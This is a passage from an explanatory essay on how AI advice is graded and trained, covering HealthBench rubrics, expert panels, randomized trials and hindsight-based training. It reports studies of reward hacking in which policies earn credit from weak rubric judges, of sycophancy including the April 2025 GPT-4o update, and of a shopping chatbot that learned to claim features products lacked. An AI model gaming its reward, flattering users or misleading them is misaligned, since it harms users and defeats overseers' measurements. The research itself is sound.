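Researchers have taken this method furthest in medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades responses against these criteria.

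To check the grader, physicians marked replies themselves, using 34 criteria that many conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 marks from 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each combination of reply and criterion usually had two marks, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1's macro-F1, the measure that Elasky and colleagues used for debate judges, was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and reported 0.707.

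These figures are well short of a perfect 1, but physicians agree with each other no better. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical language models, a different grader scored 0.698 on the same data, while physicians scored 0.672 against colleagues who had marked the same case. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.51. The professionals who compared short stories for Motwani and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.55. Kappas from different tasks are only roughly comparable, but medical advice is clearly still harder to mark than arithmetic, even with written criteria.

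The check also covers only the shared criteria. 85% of the criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?* each applied to only one conversation. These may be easier to grade than the shared criteria, since they can name a particular fact, or harder, since they can require specialist knowledge.

OpenAI's models improved quickly on HealthBench, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, according to OpenAI. The company has since introduced a successor, HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which clinicians ask professional questions, each with its own criteria from physicians. The score adjusts for length because long replies can influence automated graders.

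| Who wrote the replies | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| *When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians* | |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| *When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, September 2026* | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

The first three scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Newer versions of Astra and Fable have since come out.

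The physicians scored 43.7 although they had unlimited time and web access. The models may have written better replies, or they may have scored higher because they tend to cover everything a marker might look for, while a doctor answering a colleague may mention only what she thinks matters. Adjusting for length corrects for this only in part.

A direct comparison is some evidence that the models' lead is real. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with replies from several models. Over 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians for accuracy, communication and completeness, among other qualities. It also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for context less often than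 the physicians did. However, OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's answers using feedback from physicians, who have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, so the model may have become especially good at writing replies that physicians like.

### Training on the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues used criteria as rewards in the following way:

1. A strong model reads a medical or scientific question together with a reference answer, and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria.
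2. The policy, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the question.
3. GPT-4o-mini judges each answer. In one version it marks every criterion separately and a program adds up the weights. In the other it reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.
4. The training algorithm compares the 16 scores and makes the better answers more likely.

In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues compared training in which a judge graded responses using rubrics with training in which the same judge gave a rating from 1 to 10 without any criteria. They reported that rubrics raised the score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by up to 28%. A later version of the paper gives a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These percentages are relative to the score without rubrics, not percentage points.

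The version in which the judge gave one rating after reading the rubric did best overall. The criteria therefore seem to have helped mainly by telling the judge what to look for, and adding up the marks was not essential. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and varied what the judge could see:

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | Policy's HealthBench score |
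|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics gained 12 points over the plain rating, but a reference answer alone gained almost 8, so much of the benefit came from giving the judge any information about what a good answer contains. Criteria written by a model worked about as well as those written by physicians, provided the model had a good answer to start from.

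The HealthBench gains are less convincing because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final test. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's grading errors would have scored well in both training and the final test. This problem largely doesn't apply to the multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers, and the gain on them was much smaller.

Many of the medical questions are also unlike requests for advice. About half concern diagnosis, and one sample criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. A criterion that specific works as an answer key, and a counsellor could write few like it for the job question.

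### How policies exploit a rubric

Gunjal and two co-authors later worked with other researchers at their company, Scale AI, to test GPT-4o-mini against stronger judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), they trained a similar small policy on medical and scientific questions, with rewards from GPT-4o-mini in some runs and from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same criteria, without affecting the training.

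Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 76% |
| Share of its newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, early → late in training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
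| gpt-oss-120b's agreement with the panel before training | 92% | 92% |
| Share of its newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, the reward was still rising, but about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was for things its answers did not contain. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score kept improving to the end. Policies two and four times as large exploited the weaker judge in the same way.

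Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 wrong marks by cause. Three causes had roughly equal shares, and each is easy to imagine in career advice:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. It might credit a reply for asking about savings and debts when the reply asked only about savings.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unsaid as if the reply had stated it. "Try to leave on good terms" might count as a warning about the notice period.
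- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something on roughly the right subject. A paragraph about the job market might count as a recommendation to find another job first.

These shares barely changed during training. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

The second problem lies in the rubric itself, and it remained with the stronger judge. After medical training with that judge, the panel's models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the policy before training. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the earlier policy on 78.4% when they were not.

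| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the content of the criteria. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight was for including something in the answer, and only 8.6% was for criteria that required the judge to check that a statement was true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The reply about unemployment benefit shows the same pattern.

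Models wrote those rubrics. HealthBench's rubrics, written by physicians, put more of their weight on faults, 22.5%, but most still goes to things a reply should include. It's much easier to list five facts that belong in an answer than the ways it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving pitfalls out of their model-written rubrics made no difference to the final score, and they think models are poor at anticipating errors. A test that mostly rewards inclusion would also do little to reveal any harm from leaving pitfalls out.

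Mahmoud and colleagues did not rewrite the rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. They also ran each setting only once. Models made the comparisons that favored the untrained policy, and they may rate long answers lower than patients would. That would not explain the increase in false claims, however.

They did find a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a stronger judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. This narrowing correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked. Someone training a career adviser could use this signal too, but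 it tracks how well the policy satisfies the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric had left out unemployment benefit.

Several groups are working on remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to identify when exploitation begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing randomly chosen criteria at every step, which makes the policy's target less predictable, and Motwani and colleagues changed the criteria during training for fiction. Neither dropping nor changing criteria can penalize a fault that nobody has written down. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing faulty rubrics before training, which could help with omissions if the repair process finds them.

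### Panels that compare whole replies

Experts can judge finished replies without a list of criteria and object to anything they notice. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used expert readers to compare models' advice with the best advice from an online crowd. The study took 50 requests for advice from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline, and collected four replies to each: the comment with the most votes, a comment at the 90th percentile, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

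The raters were 161 people recruited online who said they worked as teachers, recruiters, therapists, personal trainers or in similar jobs. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but admit that the term may not strictly apply. Each rater read two requests and four replies to each, without knowing who wrote them. They rated each reply from 1 to 7 on six statements about effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness, fit with the person's situation, whether the reply aimed to please more than to guide, and whether the rater would seek advice from this source again. They then ranked the four replies to each request twice, first for overall effectiveness and then for benefit to the person over several months.

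Both models ranked clearly above both human comments, and their lead grew when raters considered the long term. Some of these threads may have been in the models' training data, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on 20 newer requests, with three members of their team as raters. GPT-4o again beat the top comment.

GPT-4o also received slightly higher ratings than the newer GPT-5 on every statement except the one about pleasing, where GPT-5 did slightly better. Kumar and colleagues infer that progress on mathematics and reasoning tests does not automatically improve advice, and that making a model less eager to please is not enough by itself to make it a better adviser. They did not test what caused the difference. One possible cause is tone, as many users missed GPT-4o's personality after GPT-5 replaced it, which is why the study included GPT-4o. However, the two models were about level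 in the overall ranking, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit could be due to chance.

A second experiment suggests how much presentation might matter. Kumar and colleagues had a model edit the top human comments and GPT-4o's replies, once on its own and once following the raters' suggestions. A new group of 49 raters then ranked the four results. The human comments that the model had edited on its own came first for overall effectiveness. They had grown from an average of 113 words to 317, although the model was told to make minimal changes. The human comments edited according to the raters' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and came last. The new raters may have been partly rewarding thorough writing, as the rubric judges did, but the experiment can't separate the effects of length and the source of the edits because the two changed together. For long-term benefit, GPT-4o's replies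 with the model's own edits came first.

A panel can catch a false claim about unemployment benefit only if someone on it knows the rules and reads carefully. The median rater in the first experiment spent about 21 minutes on the whole task, or under three minutes per reply, which is similar to the time limit in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where trained models learned to mislead their raters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had not been trained on this panel's ratings, so its verdicts are more trustworthy than they would be if developers used them as a reward.

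### What experts cannot list in advance

Expert criteria work best when the same considerations apply to nearly everyone. Any adviser would want to know about the user's savings, for example. But the user might also be caring for a parent who lives near the office, and a reply that asks about this gets no credit unless the counsellor thought to include it in the criteria. A general criterion such as "asks about personal circumstances" would help only a little, because it rewards the model for asking but not for how it uses the answer.

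The physicians' marks show some signs of this difficulty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain. The odds were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Of the seven groups of criteria, physicians disagreed most often about whether a reply had sought the right context (30.0% of cases). But fuller descriptions of the patient would remove only a small part of the disagreement, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

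Most of the variation had no identifiable source. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, including how each physician reacted to it, and from chance.

A larger panel would average out the accidental part of this, but not values that the experts share. HealthBench lists differences in risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians disagree, and physicians may agree on a criterion only because they have similar attitudes to risk. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the shared criteria as factual, procedural or normative. About 70% were classified as normative, though the models agreed only moderately. A high score therefore partly reflects how well a reply fits its markers' values. On the job question, experts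 in a cautious profession might write criteria that penalize every reply in favour of leaving, even if leaving is right for this user.

The same limit applies to the ten safety papers, because reviewers who accept the doubtful assumption behind them will not write a criterion about it. Rubric experiments are more useful for studying errors that experts can recognize after the fact. Researchers could test Mahmoud and colleagues' result fairly directly by asking physicians who have not seen the rubric to compare answers from before and after training.

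Even careful experts grade only the text of the advice, without seeing what the user does with it. A reply that recommends saving three months' expenses gets the same grade whether the user starts saving, ignores the advice or gives up after a week. For the long-term ranking, Kumar and colleagues told raters to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently for the next few months. They also asked raters to consider motivation, but raters can only guess whether the person would have followed the advice at all.

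## Advice judged by its effects on people

People ask for advice to improve something in their lives, so the most direct test of a reply about leaving a job, for example, is what happens to the person who reads it. This test can contradict a rating of the text itself. Models have outscored physicians on a medical rubric, but Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) studied the medical decisions that members of the public made with a chatbot's help and found chatbots less helpful than search engines (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). A good reply is of little use to someone who misunderstands it or forgot to mention an important symptom.

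### Why effects are slow, noisy and hard to attribute

Levitt's coin-flip study needed six months of follow-up. Even then, one person's outcome is very weak evidence about the advice, because so much else affects how people feel.

Suppose one reply to the job question leaves people a tenth of a standard deviation happier, on average, than another reply does. If one person gets the better reply and another gets the worse one, the first will be happier only about 53% of the time. A trial would need about 1,570 people per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring everyone's well-being beforehand reduces that number, but a training run compares many thousands of replies. If verdicts were right only 53% of the time, J, the multiplier for random errors, would be only about 0.06, so training would be very slow.

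It is also hard to tell what caused an outcome. Someone who resigns after talking to a chatbot might have resigned anyway. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignment had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on them. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Researchers can separate these explanations only for things they assign at random.

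### A randomized trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, run at AISI with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

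In eight of the versions, the model gave advice on the participant's topic. These covered every combination of three choices in its instructions: detailed or minimal guidance on safety, specific actions or general suggestions, and access or no access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about their hobbies or interests.

About 95% of the participants returned two to three weeks later. They reported whether they had followed the advice and repeated questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being, which the researchers combined into one score. The well-being figures below compare changes from before the conversation to this follow-up, with 95% intervals in brackets.

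| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice: personal advice, hobbies | 75.6%, 59.5% |
| Said they had followed the advice: with personal details, without | 77.7%, 73.6% |
| Well-being straight after the conversation: personal advice minus hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Well-being at follow-up: personal advice minus hobbies | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Well-being at follow-up: with personal details minus without | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
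| Well-being at follow-up: advice with personal details minus hobbies | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

Most people said they had acted on the advice, but after a few weeks they were no better off than people who had chatted about a hobby. Immediately after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. The instructions about safety and specific actions had no reliable effect on how many people followed the advice or on their well-being.

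People followed career advice less often (64.8%) than health advice (73.0%). They did not become reliably more cautious as the stakes rose, and more than 60% followed even the advice that a model judge rated high-stakes.

Rewarding a model whenever users follow its advice could teach it to flatter them. The advice in this trial was a success when measured by the share of people who followed it, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them. Developers might still choose this measure because it is much easier to collect than a change in well-being.

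Participants who followed the personal advice improved by 0.11 points more at follow-up than those who did not. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the corresponding difference in the hobby group was 0.17. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues add that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it.

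Following the advice also explains little of the small benefit from personal details. Even if following it caused the whole 0.11-point difference, four more people in every hundred doing so would raise average well-being by less than 0.005 points, about a tenth of the observed benefit. Luettgau and colleagues think the details probably made it less uncomfortable to discuss a personal problem.

Giving a model personal details about people can make them less receptive to its advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. After the first conversation, people with a personalized model were 0.34 to 0.39 points less inclined to take its advice than people with an ordinary one. The gap narrowed over the week for the model that had been given a survey about the user.

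The other personalized model relied on memories of earlier conversations, so it had none to use on the first day. Its instructions on how to personalize may have been enough to put people off. The two studies also measured different things, since Akbulut and colleagues asked about the advice right after each conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done.

### What the null result rules out

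The AISI trial is good evidence against a large benefit from one such conversation. The interval for well-being at follow-up excludes an average advantage of more than about 0.04 points over the hobby conversation, which is small because scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about one.

A small average effect is still compatible with a large benefit to a few people. Suppose the advice kept one participant in fifty from making a serious mistake and spared that person a one-point drop. The average would rise by only 0.02, well within the interval. Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm and found that about 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, but the rate was similar in every group, including the hobby group.

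The comparison also can't show whether talking to the model was better than not talking to it. Every participant had a conversation, and nearly 60% of the control group said they had followed the model's suggestions about hobbies. A group that had no conversation would have shown how much well-being changed on its own over those weeks.

Other limits come from the setting. Participants had one short session with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and nobody checked whether they had done what they reported. The researchers recruited them for a study, so few were likely to be in crisis. A filter also blocked messages that might be harmful, though a later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of all the messages the model generated. Two or three weeks may be long enough to judge advice about sleep but too short to judge advice about resigning, since the person may still be working their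 notice period.

General well-being is hard to improve, but conversations with an AI system can affect some parts of it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a purpose-built app called Flourish, found some improvement in students' positive emotions. The app is designed for repeated use, so the improvement might come as much from the amount of contact as from the quality of the advice.

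### When people prefer advice that makes them less willing to apologize

The AISI trial did not find that popular advice was harmful. The best evidence that it could be comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The study measured both what people thought of sycophantic advice and how the advice changed their intentions.

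Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and others vote on who is at fault. Voters had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the second, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

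In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues instructed the model either to affirm the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated effect of affirming replies compared with critical ones.

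| | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller in the real conflicts but in the same direction. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

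Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgments just as much. A warm tone did not change the effect either. Participants also rated the affirming and critical models as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. A developer who asked users whether advice was balanced would therefore have missed the problem.

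The affirming replies would have won all three experiments if the reference verdict had been people's ratings of quality, but lost all three if it had been their willingness to make amends. A personalization study scored only by users' preferences would not show this reversal.

Whether the affirming advice was worse depends on who was at fault. For the imagined disputes, the forum's users voted on this, though their vote reflects their own views. Nobody outside the conversation judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments also measured intentions right after the reply, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

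Another difficulty is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from affirmation making them less so.

### Three weeks of affirmation

Some of the same researchers later compared affirming advice with neutral advice over a longer period. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. To make the neutral version, they used a second model call to remove validating language from its replies. Participants who had a model discussed personal topics with it 12 times over three weeks, mostly situations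 where they had done something unwise or were considering it.

People with the affirming model found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral model did, and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent about as much time with others as before, and their general emotional well-being was no different. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

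In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming model did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral model did. Nor did it make them less able to see the other person's point of view. This somewhat supports the idea that criticism produced part of the effect in the *Science* study, but it doesn't settle the question, because people can blame someone else less and still be unwilling to apologize.

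Letting people choose a model would not remove the conflict between what they approve of and what benefits them. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming model. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Their choice was a reasonable judgment of how the conversation felt, but that is only one of the things that matter in advice.

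### User feedback and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these experiments, researchers told the models to be sycophantic. OpenAI has described how training that used customer feedback made a model more sycophantic.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

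OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable replies, and the company believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

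OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

The user trial failed as a safeguard because it had the same fault as the reward. If people give a thumbs-up to agreeable replies, they will probably also prefer an agreeable model when comparing two versions. The expert testers provided a different kind of reference, and their doubts were justified, although they had not identified sycophancy as the problem.

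This case is weaker evidence about the cause than an experiment would be. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up reward. The case does show that even a developer with a great deal of user feedback can release a model that looked better than it was because users approved of it.

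OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. To do that in training, a developer needs judgments from people who have seen how the advice turned out.

### Training on judgments made in hindsight

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get such judgments without waiting. Their premise is that someone who rates advice right after receiving it has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort this prediction. A model can then raise its rating by making the user too optimistic.

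The main experiment involved a chatbot in an online shop:

1. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.
2. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. In ordinary training, the evaluator judges the service at this point. In RLHS, the evaluator first learns how the choice turned out, for example that the television lacks 8K.
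4. The evaluator compares two such interactions and picks the better one. The chatbot then trains on these preferences.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcome. It supplied 10,000 comparisons for training smaller models from the same family.

Liang and colleagues could also calculate how well the customer had really done:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
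- A customer whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the customer pays $1,000 for a different one, the reference verdict is the calculated score, 0.8.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgments, its satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while the customer's true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Both measures rose when it was trained on judgments made with hindsight.

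The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
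| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Participants could barely tell the two chatbots apart until they saw what they had bought. A test that collected only immediate ratings, like the user trial of GPT-4o, would have found no meaningful difference between them.

Simulated outcomes can help because they need not depend on the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues recommend leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions when the simulator predicts an outcome. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution can still persuade the customer to buy it, but it cannot improve the simulated television's picture. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead users about outcomes.

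An inaccurate simulator can still reward bad advice. If it is too optimistic about freelance work, a career adviser could earn high ratings by steering people into freelancing, without lying. The simulator in the shop had little room for this kind of error because a product either has a feature or lacks it, but nobody knows how each user's life will go after they resign.

### How long to wait

Hindsight also requires a decision about when to ask. Liang and colleagues define the benefit to a user as a sum over the period after the conversation:

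utility = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ... + γᴺrₙ, where the last term is the one for period N

Here r is how well things go in each period, N is the last period counted, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later periods less weight.

Suppose resigning tomorrow would be worth +3 in the first month because of the relief, −1 a month for the next five months of looking for work, and +1 a month after that in a better job. With γ at 1, the total is +3 after one month, −2 after six months and +4 after a year, so advice to resign would look good, then bad, then good again. A follow-up after two or three weeks, as in the AISI trial, would measure only the relief.

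The values of r also depend on what the researcher counts as a benefit. In the shop, the customer's requirement defines the benefit in advance. Someone who leaves a job might gain free time but lose income, and the researcher has to weight each to calculate a total. The researcher could avoid choosing weights by asking the user for an overall judgment later, but by then the advice may have changed what the user values.

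Collecting enough real outcomes for training would be expensive. Each of the 10,000 comparisons in RLHS involved two interactions, so a version with real people would need about 20,000 follow-ups, roughly nine times as many as the AISI trial obtained. Those follow-ups would all concern one version of the model, and if advice resembles the stories in Ye and Benton's experiment, developers would have to collect new ones as training changed the replies.

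Real outcomes are more practical as a final check. Developers could train one career adviser on immediate ratings and another on simulated hindsight, randomly assign people to one or the other, and follow up over several months. Liang and colleagues could reveal the outcome in the shop within minutes, but the career trial would test whether the simulator had predicted anything about people's real lives.

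## Whether results carry over from one kind of task to another

The real outcomes of career advice arrive too slowly to guide most training, so the developer of a career adviser would have to rely largely on results from other tasks. Skills might carry over, so that a model trained on mathematics also gives better advice, and so might findings about methods, so that the best training method for mathematics is also the best for advice.

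A stand-in task only has to rank the training methods correctly. The skill a model learns on it does not have to carry over to other tasks, as it must for a training proxy to be useful. Ye and Benton, for example, compared methods and did not test whether the model that wrote stories could also plan research.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Developers usually train models on mathematics by checking answers and on conversation by using a reward model. If the two kinds of training give different results, the cause could be the prompts or the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately, which provides evidence about both skills and methods.

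Every training run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no training in conversation, and used the same training algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000). The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), chat requests such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, or a mixture. The reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. Only the reward model could be used for chat requests, because they have no answer key.

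In the table, the last two columns show how often a model judge preferred the response to one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
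| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics and code by similar amounts. Training on chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training with answer checks scored slightly higher on the harder AIME competition problems, at 14.3% compared with 11.7%.

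Scores on open-ended tasks depended on both the prompts and the reward. Switching from answer checks to the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with mathematics problems as prompts, and 12.7 points with web questions. The same pattern appeared in a model twice the size. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when responses to the prompts can differ in more than their final answers.

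Mathematics would therefore have been a poor stand-in for choosing a reward for conversation. A researcher who compared answer checks with the reward model on MATH500 would have seen almost no difference. On MBPP, a second coding test, answer checks scored about five points higher, so she might have chosen them even though they do worse on open-ended requests.

Training on mathematics seemed to improve conversation, raising the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2. Much of this gain may come from learning to finish an answer, because the untrained model hit the length limit on a quarter of the prompts. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Training on mathematics with answer checks raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 45.9.

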